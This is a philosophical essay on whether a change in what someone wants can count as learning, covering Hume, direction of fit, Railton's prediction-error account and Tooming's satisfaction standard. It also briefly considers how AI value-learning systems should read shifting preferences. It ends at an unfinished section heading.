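# When a change in what someone wants counts as learning, and what this means for AI systems that learn human values

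## What is a change in desire, and what would make it learning?

A person's desires change when they start wanting something, stop wanting it, or want it more or less strongly. People often describe such changes as discoveries, saying that they have learned what they want or found out that something was not worth having. This language fits beliefs, because a new belief can be true where the old one was false. Philosophers have long disputed whether it also fits desires. *Desire* (Pettit 1998), an encyclopedia entry, lists as an open question whether desire has to answer to evidence and truth, as belief does. Some philosophers hold that experience can show a desire to be mistaken. Others hold that one desire merely replaces another, and that any learning happens in the beliefs around it. The dispute now matters in practice because engineers build AI systems that work out what people want and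 act on it, and people keep changing what they want.

### The vocabulary

A desire is a state of wanting something to be so. Its object is what the person wants, and its intensity is how much they want it.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), a woman called Nora wants tea. This could mean that she wants to drink a cup soon, to drink one some day, or to have a cup without drinking it, and a different event would fulfil each desire. Most theorists therefore treat the object of a desire as a state of affairs (that Nora drinks a cup of tea soon) and not as a thing (tea). We need to know the exact object to tell whether a desire has changed. If Nora turns down a stale cup, her desire may not have changed, because she may have wanted fresh tea from the start.

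Burdman (2025), in *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, argues that the intensity of a desire has several dimensions: how strongly the person feels it, how highly they value its object, how hard it pushes them to act, how long it lasts and how often it comes back. A desire can be strong in some of these ways and weak in others. Someone who longs for a distant war to end, and thinks about it every day, may feel no push to act because nothing they could do would help. Smokers report stronger cravings when experimenters lead them to expect a cigarette soon, but Burdman takes this to be a change in how pressing the desire feels, not in its strength. So "she wants it less now" can describe several different changes.

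A standing desire is a lasting disposition to want something, while an occurrent desire is a passing episode of wanting it. Burdman gives the example of a student who wants to graduate. She still wants to while she is asleep, so her desire is a standing one. He contrasts her with a pregnant woman who does not usually like strawberries but craves them one day. Her craving is occurrent and need not come from a lasting disposition. The dispute about learning mostly concerns standing desires, since episodes of wanting come and go all day without any change in the person's standing desires.

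An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake, and an instrumental desire is a desire for something as a means to something else. One desire can be both. For example, a father may want his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. It is easy to see how a purely instrumental desire can change through learning. A man who wants to catch the train to Leeds only to see his sister will stop wanting to catch it when he hears that she is in London. His desire changes because he has learned a fact about his sister. It is harder to say whether a desire that doesn't depend on a belief about means can change in a similar way.

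A preference is a ranking of options, and it depends on both beliefs and desires. A credence is how strongly someone believes something, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Suppose a commuter wants to reach the office by nine. Her credence that the train will get her there in time is 0.9, and her credence that the bus will is 0.6, so, other things being equal, she prefers the train. Then she hears of a signal failure, her credence in the train drops to 0.2, and she prefers the bus. Her preference has reversed, but she still wants to arrive by nine just as much as before.

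Rankings can also change just because the question is asked differently. In a 1971 experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, people chose between two bets of almost equal expected value (around $4) and then named the price they would pay to play each one. Many chose one bet but offered more money for the other. Anyone who infers a change of desire from a change of preference therefore has to rule out at least a new belief and a different way of asking.

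Peter Railton, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, describes how decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, usually treats credences (degrees of belief) and intrinsic preferences in a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017). The theory has rules for how a rational person acquires and revises credences, but it takes intrinsic preferences as given and requires only that they be coherent. On this picture, someone can revise a credence well or badly, but a change in an intrinsic preference is open to criticism only if the resulting set is incoherent. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues note in *Preference Change* that most models of rational action let preferences change only when beliefs do. They think this is too narrow, because preferences also change when a possibility that nobody had foreseen comes to light, and sometimes without any change in belief that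 anyone could specify.

None of these definitions settles what a desire fundamentally is. Schroeder's *Desire* (2006) reports three main answers from philosophers who work closely with the sciences: that desires essentially lead to action, that their essence is pleasure, and that they essentially open us to learning from reward. Lauria and Deonna's *Introduction* (2017) to the collection that contains Railton's chapter contrasts the common view that desire is motivation with an older view that to desire something is to evaluate it positively. The choice between these two views bears on the question of learning, because an evaluation might be mistaken, whereas a bare push towards action does not seem like something that could be. Philosophers also often use "desire" to mean any mental state that motivates, so that even someone who goes grimly to the dentist counts as desiring to go (PhilPapers,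 *Desire and Motivation*).

### Five changes

The main example in this discussion comes from Railton. A law graduate gets her dream job at a leading private firm in New York. She is clever and works very hard, and she becomes a partner well ahead of schedule. She has wanted this for a long time, but life as a partner persistently disappoints her, and she stops wanting it. She says, "I've learned that this isn't the life I want after all".

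Four other changes are worth having beside it:

- A diner sits down hungry and wants the food less with each course, until he pushes the plate away.
- A child who has always played happily near bees is afraid of them after a sting and wants to stay indoors.
- A man who finds free jazz unpleasant makes himself listen to it for a year, and ends up wanting to hear it for its own sake.
- A woman who has never given watches a thought sees advertisement after advertisement in which attractive, confident people wear one brand, and begins to crave that watch.

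The diner's place on the list is debatable. Railton separates desires from drives, and he describes hunger, as people typically conceive of it, as a bodily state that motivates without needing an object. A person is not hungry *that* something be so. The blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 52* (2018) objects that a theory that excludes hunger, thirst, sex and pain leaves out key examples of desire and is no longer a theory of desire. On the definition used here, the diner's wish to eat what is on the table counts as a desire because it has an object, whether or not his hunger also counts.

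In each of these cases, an experience changed what the person wanted. That cannot be enough for learning, because then the watch advertisements would have taught the woman something just by changing what she wanted.

### A working test of learning

What would be enough? A useful test should not decide in advance that desires pass it or that they fail. Here is one. A change in a mental state counts as learning when:

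1. there is a standard for states of that kind, and the change itself does not fix what the standard is;
2. the change moves the state towards the standard;
3. it does so because the state responds to evidence about the standard.

A change in desire that fails on any of these counts is a mere change, welcome or not.

Correcting a belief about a train time clearly counts as learning. Suppose a traveller is fairly sure that her train leaves at 10.15, and her credence that it leaves at 10.05, the actual time, is only 0.1. She reads the departure board, and her credence in 10.05 rises to 0.99. The standard is the actual departure time, which doesn't depend on what she thinks. Her belief moved closer to the truth because she read a board whose displayed time depends on when the train leaves.

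If any part were missing, the change would not count as learning. If she had switched to 10.05 on a hunch, she would be right only by luck. Railton makes the related point that a belief that one's basement is leaking can match the facts even if it began as sheer guesswork. If the board had been out of date and shown 10.25, she would have responded sensibly to the evidence but ended up no nearer the truth. Railton gives the example of a text message announcing that he is back in town. Even if he is sincere and the reader is careful, nobody can learn from the message that he is back unless he is.

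The need for an independent standard is easy to overlook with trains, because nobody is tempted to think the traveller's opinion determines the timetable. With desires, people may be tempted to use the person's own desires as the standard. If the woman who craves the watch judges her past by what she wants now, her old indifference looks like a mistake, and every change of desire would count as learning. If she judges by what she wanted before, every change looks like a step in the wrong direction, and none would count as learning. Either way, she would judge every change the same, so she couldn't find out whether this one was learning.

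The test refers to a standard rather than to truth because a person can revise a credence of 0.9 well or badly, even though it is neither true nor false. It can still be closer to or further from the truth. Railton relies on this point when he denies that only states with truth conditions can undergo learning. The point allows for a standard suited to desires but doesn't show that there is one.

This test is a tool for comparing cases, not an accepted definition, and some authors would reject it. Railton comes close to it when he says that acquiring a new desire can be a form of learning if the change results from responsiveness to relevant evidence and the new valuation corresponds to a genuine value. The test will seem too loose to anyone who thinks learning must end in the possession of a fact, and too strict to those who use "learning" as psychologists often do, for the lasting effects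 of reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal that explains how intrinsic desires begin in terms of such effects. A baby's mother is often there just before it gets a dry bottom and a full stomach, and by association the baby comes to want her presence for its own sake. Rationality plays no part in this proposal. The baby has learned in the psychologist's sense, whether or not its new desire has moved towards any standard.

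The test gives uneven results in the other cases. The advertisements seem to fail on evidence whatever the standard is, since pictures of confident people give almost no information about what owning the watch is like. The bee sting case depends largely on degree. If the standard is how much harm bees are likely to do, some caution brings the child nearer to it, but a terror of gardens overshoots. The year of jazz is harder to judge. Practice may have let the man hear something good that was already there, or repetition may simply have produced a liking, and these look the same from the outside. Philosophers disagree about which of the lawyer's states changed in response to her disappointment, and about what standard, if any, it could have moved towards. The usual reason for doubt is direction of fit, the idea that beliefs should change to match the world, whereas the world should change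 to match desires.

### Learning and improvement

An improvement is a change for the better by some stated standard, and it can happen without learning. Burdman describes how addictive cravings keep returning even in people who suffer serious harm and recognize that their drug use causes it. Imagine a pill that removes such a craving overnight. This is a clear improvement by the standard of the person's health, and the person may well be grateful for it. But the person has learned nothing, because the pill acts on the mechanism that produces the craving without drawing on any evidence about the drug. It would have worked just as well if the drug had been harmless, or good for them.

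Learning can also come without improvement. A patient who reads an accurate prognosis has learned something, but she may be unhappier in her remaining months because of it. Whether a change was for the better and whether it came about through responsiveness to evidence are therefore separate questions. Someone who denies that intrinsic desires ever change through learning can still think some changes in them are better than others. They can prefer the pill to the watch advertisements, as long as their reason isn't that the pill corrected an error.

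### Why the question arises for AI

Value learning means inferring what people want or value from their choices, words or feedback, so that an AI system can act on it. A common method is to give the system a reward function, a numerical score of outcomes that represents what the person wants, and to adjust the scores until they fit the person's behaviour. This is hard even when wants are stable, and harder when they change. Suppose a system orders dinner for a man who asked for steak for three years but has asked for lentils for the past fortnight. The new preference might correct the old one. Perhaps he ordered steak out of habit and never much liked it, in which case the system should also rethink whatever else it inferred from those three years. The new preference might instead replace the old one, so that the steak orders reflected what he wanted at the time but are now out of date. Or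 perhaps the system should discount the new preference, because he is in a passing mood or has just watched a persuasive advertisement for lentils, and keep planning for a man who likes steak. Each interpretation gives a different reward function. A fortnight of orders is compatible with all three, so the system's designer has to make a further assumption about what kind of change has taken place.

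## Why is it said that desires cannot be false?

The designer of the dinner-ordering system could treat the switch to lentils as correcting a desire only if desires can be correct or incorrect. Many philosophers deny that they can. Their main argument comes from David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40).

### Hume's argument

Hume writes about "passions", a word that covers desires and also emotions such as hope, fear and grief. His argument has four steps:

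1. Something is contrary to truth or reason only if it is a copy that disagrees with what it copies.
2. A passion is an "original existence". It has no "representative quality" that would make it a copy of anything else.
3. So a passion cannot disagree with anything in the way that a bad copy disagrees with its original.
4. So a passion cannot be contrary to truth or reason.

In support of step 2, Hume compares being angry with being thirsty, ill or more than five feet tall. People can be wrong about a man's height, but the height itself is not a mistake about anything. Hume thinks a man's anger is likewise just a fact about him.

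Hume gives a second version of the argument later in the *Treatise*, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*. He defines reason as the discovery of truth or falsehood, and truth as agreement either with the relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or with matters of fact. Passions cannot agree or disagree with anything in this way, so they are neither true nor false. This version shows that the argument rules out correct desires as well as mistaken ones. If no passion can be contrary to reason, none can conform to it either, so a cruel man who comes to want kinder things has not come closer to any truth by wanting them.

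Hume concludes that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, or to prefer what one admits is one's own lesser good to the greater. In the second case, the person has no false belief about which good is greater, so there is no error to correct by reasoning. On Hume's view, the strength of a desire has causes, but it can't be unreasonably great or small. A trivial good can produce a stronger desire than a great one, and he finds this no more remarkable than a one-pound weight lifting a hundred pounds because of where it sits on a machine.

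Step 2 looks vulnerable, because people are usually angry at somebody, and a desire always has an object. If Hume meant that passions are sensations that are not about anything, he was wrong about desires. *The Myth of Original Existence* (2002), an article in *Hume Studies*, notes that many readers take him to mean that passions contain no ideas, although he never says so. His argument still works if step 2 claims only that a desire does not present its object as a fact. For example, a belief that it will rain and a desire that it rain have the same object, but if it doesn't rain, the belief is false while the desire is only unfulfilled. This weaker claim seems right, but it leaves open whether a desire presents its object in some other way that could be mistaken, for instance as good.

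### Two mistakes that belong to beliefs

Hume allows two situations in which people have some excuse for calling a passion unreasonable. The passion may rest on a false supposition, or the person may choose means that will not achieve what the passion is for. In his example, a man sees a disagreeable fruit from a distance, thinks it delicious, and tries to reach it in a way that won't work. Hume counts two errors here, a false belief about the taste and a false belief about the method, and insists that there is no third. Even in these cases, he says, the judgement is unreasonable, not the passion. Once someone convinces the man that the fruit tastes bad, his longing stops.

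The man who gave up the train to Leeds was mistaken about means, but the lawyer who stopped wanting to be a partner is more like the man with the fruit. A follower of Hume can say that she believed a partner's life would be absorbing, found that it wasn't, and lost the desire that rested on this belief. She did learn something, but only her belief became more accurate. Her desire for an absorbing life may not have changed.

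This explanation covers many cases, but it is hard to test. Hume says that our passions yield the moment we see that a supposition was false. Yet the addictive cravings that Burdman describes persist even when the person knows the drug is harmful. A defender of Hume can answer that the craving never rested on a belief that the drug was harmless, which is plausible for cravings. But if the only sign that a desire rested on a belief is that the two disappear together, no case could count against Hume, because any desire that persisted would be classed as independent of the belief. To apply his division to the lawyer, we need other evidence of what her desire rested on.

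### Direction of fit

Hume mostly argued about what passions are not. Modern philosophers have tried to say how desires do differ from beliefs, usually starting from an example in Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the list includes butter and the man comes home with margarine. His mistake was in the shopping, and he can't correct it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. But if the detective wrote "butter", the mistake is in the detective's record, and he should change the word.

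A belief is like the detective's record, in that it is mistaken if it doesn't match the world. A desire is like the shopping list, so a mismatch doesn't mean anything is wrong with it, and if anything should change, it is the world.

Michael Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, tried to replace this metaphor with a claim about cause and effect. A belief tends to disappear when the person perceives that things are not as they believe, whereas a desire tends to remain when the person perceives that things are not as they want, and it disposes them to bring about what they want. For example, suppose one man believes that the window is shut and another wants it to be shut. When both feel a draught and see that it is open, the first stops believing that it is shut, while the second still wants it shut and gets up to close it.

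Hopes and wishes have the same direction of fit as desires. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare record that Smith considered this and restated his theory in terms of "pro-attitudes", a wider class that includes hopes and wishes. He did not regard the point as a deep objection, but it does mean that direction of fit is shared by a whole family of attitudes and is not special to desire.

Smith's contrast also concerns only evidence that the desired thing has not happened. The lawyer had no such evidence, since she did become a partner. Even if Smith is right that desires persist when people learn they are unfulfilled, that does not settle whether or how desires should change when people experience getting what they wanted.

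### Contradiction and conflict

Another contrast between beliefs and desires concerns how pairs of them conflict. In "Ethical Consistency" (1965), reprinted in *Problems of the Self*, Bernard Williams compares moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and conflicts of desire. He focuses on beliefs that are logically consistent with each other but cannot both be true given the facts.

Suppose a woman believes that a meeting is on the last Friday of the month and also that it is on the 24th. These beliefs don't contradict each other, but then she looks at a calendar and sees that the last Friday is the 31st. At least one of her beliefs must be false, and she can't knowingly go on holding both. Suppose she also wants both to attend the meeting and to spend that day with her sister, who lives abroad. When she finds that she can't do both, she has to choose, but she can go on wanting both, because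 the conflict means only that the two desires can't both be fulfilled. If she goes to the meeting, she may regret missing her sister, and her regret doesn't show that she has failed to notice anything.

If desires were a kind of belief about a single matter of fact, we would expect to have a reason to revise one when we discover that two conflict. Often we have no such reason, which is some support for Hume. It is weaker support for the claim that desires have no standard at all, because things that have standards can also interfere with each other. A musician can't play the violin and the piano at the same time, but that doesn't mean she plays either badly.

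### What the objections leave standing

The most detailed attack on Smith's proposal comes from Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. Smith wanted to explain what beliefs and desires are, so his explanation could not assume the notion of belief. But it relies on a perception that is supposed to drive out a belief, and if perceiving that the window is open is partly believing that it is open, the explanation is circular. In his later book *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith avoids this by speaking of a perception "with the content that not p", which a person can have without believing that not p. Sobel and Copp reply that such a perception need not disturb a belief. For example, an experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry.

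They also offer counterexamples involving both beliefs and desires. Fred stays sure that it won't rain even while admitting that the black clouds overhead make it look as though it will. Jim believes that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance to the contrary would change his mind. Smith's account predicts that these beliefs will tend to disappear in such circumstances, but they persist. Sue supports the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, only while they are winning. When they start to lose, she stops wanting them to win and switches to another team, although Smith's account predicts that her desire will tend to last.

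One might reply that Sue really wants to support whichever team wins. Sobel and Copp answer that she can do this only by wanting a particular team to win, and this is the desire that disappears.

Sue's desire changes promptly with evidence about who is winning, yet we would hardly say that she keeps learning which team to support. She meets one condition of the working test, since evidence produces the change, but it is unclear what standard her new loyalty comes closer to meeting. So even if a desire changes in response to evidence, the change may not be learning.

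Another way to defend direction of fit is to make it normative, defining it by how beliefs and desires *ought* to respond to the world rather than how they do. Fred's stubborn belief is then no counterexample, since a belief can persist when it ought not to. Sobel and Copp object that if we say a belief ought to be held only when it is true, while a desire can properly be held when its object is not the case, we have already assumed that beliefs can be true and desires can't. They also think beliefs and desires are subject to different norms because they are different kinds of state, so the norms can't be what makes them different. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) starts from a standard objection to Smith's analysis, raises a similar problem for an account by the philosopher Lloyd Humberstone, and proposes a normative account in their place.

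If Sobel and Copp are right, direction of fit may be only a metaphor that gives an intuitive sense of the difference between beliefs and desires. But they still say that desires are "not capable of truth", and they expect beliefs and desires to differ in several ways, including the part each plays in inference. Their criticism therefore weakens one explanation of Hume's conclusion without weakening the conclusion itself.

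### From "cannot be false" to "cannot be learned"

Even if no desire is true or false, it doesn't follow that desires can't be learned, because learning a skill doesn't end in something true or false either. A woman who is learning to swim breaststroke goes under whenever she takes a breath. Over several weeks she changes the timing of her kick until she can cross the pool comfortably. This change in her skill passes the working test. Whether a stroke keeps her afloat depends on the water and her body, not on her opinion of the stroke, and she gets closer to a stroke that works by responding to what happens when she breathes.

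The point doesn't depend on skills alone, because it also holds for credences. This matters because some philosophers would say that a skill is a body of knowledge about how to do something, which would make truth relevant to skills.

The argument against learning therefore needs a further premise. In full, it goes like this:

1. Desires are neither true nor false.
2. A change in a state counts as learning only if it moves the state towards a standard that the change itself does not fix.
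3. Desires have no such standard of their own, whether truth or anything else.
4. So no change in a desire counts as learning, although the beliefs around it may change through learning.

Hume's argument that desires copy nothing supports the first premise. It does not establish the third, which is a much stronger claim, because the swimmer's skill copies nothing either. Hume himself plainly thinks that some things that are neither true nor false can still be assessed. He says that actions, which he puts in this category along with desires, can be laudable or blameable, although they can't be reasonable or unreasonable. It is not obvious, though, that a desire could come to deserve praise or blame by responding to evidence.

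Modern followers of Hume disagree about how much reasoning can change desires. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, defends the principle that reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among its premises. He points out that although Smith relies on direction of fit, he allows more than this. Smith thinks people can gain or lose even underived desires, which do not come from other desires, by asking whether their desires form a coherent and unified whole. Sinhababu thinks this concedes too much for a Humean. But even his stricter principle would not supply the missing premise, because it restricts only reasoning, and the swimmer did not improve her stroke by reasoning from premises. Sinhababu also treats the principle as a contingent truth about desires, so it does not follow from what a desire is.

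Desires can be fulfilled or unfulfilled, much as strokes can work or fail, but fulfilment is not the standard for judging desires. A stroke that fails is a bad stroke, while a desire for a distant war to end is not a bad desire because the war goes on. This part of the direction-of-fit idea holds up best against the objections. It rules out the most obvious standard but does not show that there are no others.

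A defender of the third premise can take the comparison with skills further. Whether a stroke is good depends on what the swimmer wants it for. A racer needs speed, and someone swimming to relax does not. So the standard for a skill seems to come from a desire, and it is hard to see where the standard for the desire could come from. Anscombe distinguished mistakes in judgement from mistakes in performance. Philosophers usually explain this distinction by direction of fit, and Frost (2012) develops it into an account of intentional action. In these terms, the swimmer's early strokes and buying margarine are both mistakes in performance, because the performance is measured against the desire.

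This is a serious reply, but something can set a standard and also be judged by one. Suppose a cook writes a shopping list for a cake and leaves out the eggs. Her husband buys everything on the list, and the cake fails because the list was wrong. Anscombe's example does not exclude this, because she says where the mistake lies only for cases in which a mismatch between the list and the purchases "and this alone" counts as one. A Humean will answer that the cook had a false belief about what goes into a cake, which is a mistake about means. That is true, but the answer depends on the list serving a further purpose. An intrinsic desire serves no further purpose, so if it has a standard, the standard must come from somewhere else.

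Archer (2013), in *The Rational Significance of Desire*, compares desire to a coin flip. Both can select one course of action over another, but Archer argues that we have not established that desire guides us rationally in doing so. His comparison is about whether desires give us reasons to act, but it also illustrates what the third premise would mean if it were true. A coin can't land on the wrong side, so it can't get better at landing. Those who think a change in desire can be learning have to name something that a desire could get wrong. Some point to whether people like what they wanted once they have it, and others to whether it was good, on the view that to desire something is to represent it as good. Their opponents have to show that no standard, including these two, applies to the desire itself rather than only to the beliefs that come with it.

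## Does experience correct desires?

Peter Railton thinks a desire can be wrong because it includes an expectation about how satisfying or beneficial its object will be, which experience can confirm or disappoint. He set out the idea in "That Obscure Object, Desire" (2012), an address to the American Philosophical Association, and developed it in "Learning as an Inherent Dynamic of Belief and Desire" (2017), his chapter in *The Nature of Desire*. Critics can agree that experience changes desires in this way and still deny that the change corrects anything except a belief.

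### What Railton thinks a desire is

In the address, Railton responds to philosophers who think that a desire, understood as a bare disposition to act, is too primitive to give anyone a reason to do anything. One of them, Warren Quinn, imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across. The man gets no pleasure from it, doesn't want to hear music or news, and can't say why he does it. According to a reader's notes on the address, *Railton, Peter* (2013), Railton seems to agree with Quinn that this man lacks a desire. For Railton, someone who wants a thing both strives to get it and is attracted to it because they see it in a favourable light, and the man with the radios feels no such attraction.

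Railton then adds feedback. Fear and confidence guide what people do, and the results make people more or less afraid or confident. He thinks desire works in the same way. In the 2017 chapter he gives matching definitions of belief and desire, which Alonzo Fyfe, who writes a blog on ethics, quotes in *On Desire 2018. Part 53* (2018). Each state has three parts:

| | Belief that p | Desire that p |
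|---|---|---|
| Attitude to a representation | Some degree of confidence in p | Some degree of positive feeling towards p |
| Expectation it produces | That things are, or will be, as p portrays them | That p will be satisfying or beneficial, along with motivation to bring p about or sustain it |
| Response to experience | Confidence grows or shrinks as experience meets or violates the expectation | The positive feeling grows or shrinks as experience meets, exceeds or disappoints the expectation |

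Suppose a man believes a lake is warm enough to swim in and wants to spend a week beside it. When he gets into the water, the cold can make him doubt his belief. Over the week, boredom can weaken his desire, even though he is getting exactly the week he wanted.

Lauria and Deonna note that direction of fit seems to imply that only beliefs can be learned, since learning involves keeping track of facts. But Railton can accept that a desire isn't mistaken just because it hasn't been satisfied. He is interested in the mismatch that occurs when people get what they wanted and it falls short of what they expected, as it did for the lawyer.

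The account also applies to the woman who craves the watch. In discussing advertising, Railton's address suggests that by liking an image, people can come to want what it represents. She likes an image of the watch and so expects owning it to be good, but she has had no experience that could test this. If she buys the watch and it does nothing for her, her craving should fade. Addiction is different because the feedback breaks down. In the psychology that Railton draws on, addictive drugs act directly on the brain's "wanting" system, so the compulsion can persist after the pleasure has gone. His claim is therefore about how desires normally work, and some desires don't change in response to disappointment at all.

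### The simplest update rule

Railton's definition tells us in which direction a desire will change, but not by how much. The simplest rule with the same structure is:

new value = old value + rate × (experienced value − expected value)

The old value is what the person currently expects, so it equals the expected value. The difference in brackets is the prediction error, which is how good the outcome was minus how good the person expected it to be. The rate, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of this error that each experience corrects.

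Suppose the law graduate expects life as a partner to be worth 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. It turns out to be worth 0.3, and her rate is 0.2. The numbers are made up, but they show how the rule works:

| Update | Expected | Experienced | Prediction error | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.30 | −0.32 | 0.556 |

Each update closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so the steps get smaller. After *n* updates the value is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ, which is about 0.35 after ten. This fits Railton's description of her disappointment as persistent, since one bad month would not have moved her far. If her rate were 1, the value would drop to 0.3 after the first month, but a single very good month would then send it all the way back up.

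The rule also covers pleasant surprises. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, describes Marge, who finds the thought of eating frog legs disgusting, tries them to avoid upsetting her host, and loves them. If she expected a value of 0.1 and the taste was worth 0.9, her expected value rises to 0.26 at the same learning rate. If an outcome is exactly as good as expected, the error is zero and the expected value stays the same.

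The rule takes the experienced value as an input and gives us no way to check it. Suppose the lawyer was depressed throughout her first year as a partner, and no job would have felt better to her than 0.1. The rule would still move her value toward 0.1. We might say that the year misled her about the job, but then we are judging her experience by some other standard, such as how the job would feel to her when she was well. The rule describes how an expectation adjusts to experience, but it doesn't show that experience is a good guide to anything.

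It is also unclear which of these numbers is the desire. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder hold that wanting something for its own sake consists in one's reward system, the brain system behind learning from reward, treating it as a reward when it arrives. Pober argues that it consists in the system's expectation that the thing will be rewarding. On his theory, the lawyer's desire would be the number that fell from 0.8 to 0.556. On Arpaly and Schroeder's, it would seem to be the 0.3, which never changed, and experience would have corrected only a prediction. Pober's theory fits her history better, because she worked for years to become a partner and it would be strange to say that she had hardly wanted it. But if the desire is an expectation, a follower of Hume will ask how it differs from a belief.

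### Satisfaction as the standard

In *Desire's Own Reasons*, Uku Tooming tries to explain why experience should count as a standard for desires. He asks which considerations count for or against a desire because of the kind of state a desire is, and he uses belief as his model. A patient might benefit from believing that she will recover, but the benefit is no evidence that she will, and people find it easier to believe something on evidence than because the belief would be useful. Evidence counts for or against a belief as a belief because it bears on whether the belief is true. Tooming looks for a similar standard of correctness for intrinsic desires, one that they have because they are desires, and for reasons that explain why a particular desire meets it.

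He sets two requirements for these reasons:

- Effectiveness: the processes that strengthen and weaken desires must respond to the reasons directly, without the person having to work out what to do about the desire.
- Accessibility: a person who is properly aware of such a reason must be able to see that wanting the thing is a fitting response, though this needn't involve explicit reflection.

Tooming first rejects fulfilment as the standard for correct desires, because a fact that explains why something came about gives nobody a reason to want it. A weather front may explain why it is raining, but it isn't a reason to want rain. Another possible standard is whether the person wants to have the desire, as a lapsed pianist might want to want to practise, which raises the question of what makes this further desire correct. If the answer is a still higher desire, an infinite regress threatens,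 and if it is something else, that is the real standard.

He also rejects absolute goodness as a standard. He argues that ordinary people's desires do not seem to respond to it reliably, and that many good things have no connection with a given person, who could hardly see why *she* should want them. He thinks goodness for the person comes closer but is too vague. A thing can be good for someone as a tool or as part of a flourishing life, for example, and perhaps only some of these ways of being good affect what people want. Tooming doesn't deny that desires can be judged by these other standards, but he claims that they don't supply the reasons he is looking for.

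Tooming's own proposal is subjective satisfaction, which means that the person is satisfied with what they got. A boy can get the ice cream he wanted and still be disappointed with it. Tooming doesn't analyse satisfaction any further, but he denies that it is pleasure. Someone can be satisfied because they are relieved, without feeling much pleasure, and direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres might be pleasant without being satisfying. Subjective satisfaction most closely resembles satisfaction with one's life as a whole, except that it is directed at one thing. On this view, the dill in a mushroom soup is a reason to want the soup if it helps explain why eating it would be satisfying.

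Tooming mainly argues that desires respond to satisfaction. Repeated disappointment tends to weaken a desire, and an unexpectedly good experience can strengthen one or create a new one. He answers the objection that desires usually disappear when people get what they want, however good it was, by saying that only the occurrent desire disappears. After a delicious ice cream, the craving is gone, but the person is more likely to crave one on another day, so the standing desire has grown stronger.

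People can also imagine getting what they want, and Tooming thinks this regulates desires in much the same way. The desire grows if the imagined outcome seems satisfying and shrinks if it seems disappointing. He cites experiments in which people became more willing to help someone after vividly imagining doing so, and others in which food cravings grew when people pictured the food in an appealing way.

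These findings show that desires respond to how satisfying something *seems*. The watch advertisements plausibly work this way too, by making it easy to picture ownership as appealing. Tooming accepts that people often misjudge how satisfied they will be, but he concludes only that regulation through imagination is prone to error. He still holds that apparent satisfaction guides it. This is a fair reply, since eyesight is prone to error too. Still, imagination can only draw on what someone already believes or remembers. Picturing life as a partner might remind a graduate how much she hates evening phone calls, but it can't give her new evidence about how many calls partners get.

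This limits what people can learn about desires they can fulfil only once, such as a desire to climb Everest for the first time. The climber can't revise this desire after reaching the summit, because by then she no longer has it. Tooming says that imagination still regulates it through the same mechanism as repeatable desires, so the same standard applies. He accepts that a creature capable only of one-off desires would not have this standard. His answer explains how the climber's desire could be mistaken, since the summit might disappoint her, but not how she could find this out in time to revise it. The lawyer had never been a partner before either, but she could learn from her disappointment only because being a partner goes on for years, which gave her time to stop wanting it.

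Desires about what happens after one's death are harder for Tooming to account for. A woman who wants people in the next century to live well will not be there to be satisfied. Tooming replies that she would be satisfied if she existed then and knew about it, and he counts this as a reason for her desire. But this reply fails for a man who wants people to remember him after his death, because if he were alive to be satisfied, he would not have what he wanted. Tooming tentatively suggests that the satisfaction of people close to us can also count, since the desires of spouses or relatives become attuned to one another's satisfaction. This would help the man if his family were glad to remember him. Otherwise, Tooming accepts the surprising result that it is easier to have reasons of this kind for wanting other people to do well after one's death than for wanting something for oneself.

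His reply about future people has another problem. If the woman would be satisfied to see them living well, that may be only because she already wants them to. Her satisfaction would then result from her desire, so it could hardly show that she was right to have that desire.

### Did the lawyer want something else?

Fyfe argues in *On Desire 2018. Part 55* (2018) that the lawyer wanted certain qualities she believed partnership in a big firm would have, not partnership itself. He compares her to someone who drinks from a cup expecting hot chocolate and tastes coffee. The drinker wanted hot chocolate and has found out that the cup doesn't contain any. We wouldn't say that this corrected a desire to drink whatever was in the cup. Hume says much the same about a man who longs for a fruit that turns out to taste bad.

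Tooming responds to an objection of this form from the philosopher David Braun, in which someone disappointed with an ice cream must also have wanted to eat something delicious. One of his three replies is that desires strengthen and weaken after good and bad experiences largely regardless of whether the person wants them to. That seems true, but it doesn't answer Fyfe, whose objection requires only that the man with the cup wants hot chocolate, not that he wants to lose interest in the cup.

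Tooming also says that if the disappointment comes from frustrating another desire, this suggests that the original desire was instrumental, and his account concerns only intrinsic desires. This is consistent, but it rules out the lawyer as an example if she wanted partnership for the sake of, say, absorbing work. He needs cases in which no other desire explains the disappointment, and he assumes without argument that intrinsic desires provide them. His last reply is that even if satisfaction consists in fulfilling some privileged set of desires, people can still use satisfaction to evaluate their other desires. That would be a useful standard, but there would be no standard for evaluating the privileged desires themselves, and Hume's followers could say that these were the only intrinsic desires all along.

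We can check Fyfe's reading against the facts of a case. Before he drank, the man with the cup could have said that he wanted hot chocolate, and he would have swapped the cup for one he knew contained it. After tasting the coffee, he wants hot chocolate as much as ever. If the lawyer is like him, she would have accepted an equally absorbing job elsewhere, and she will leave the firm still looking for one. But suppose she had turned down more interesting work because she wanted to be a partner, and now she can't name anything that the job lacks. Fyfe would then have to attribute to her a desire that never showed in anything she said or did. He could say that she wanted a satisfying life, but if that desire lies behind all the others, then people want friends, music and even their children's happiness only as means to it, and hardly any desires are intrinsic.

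### Five structures a desire might have

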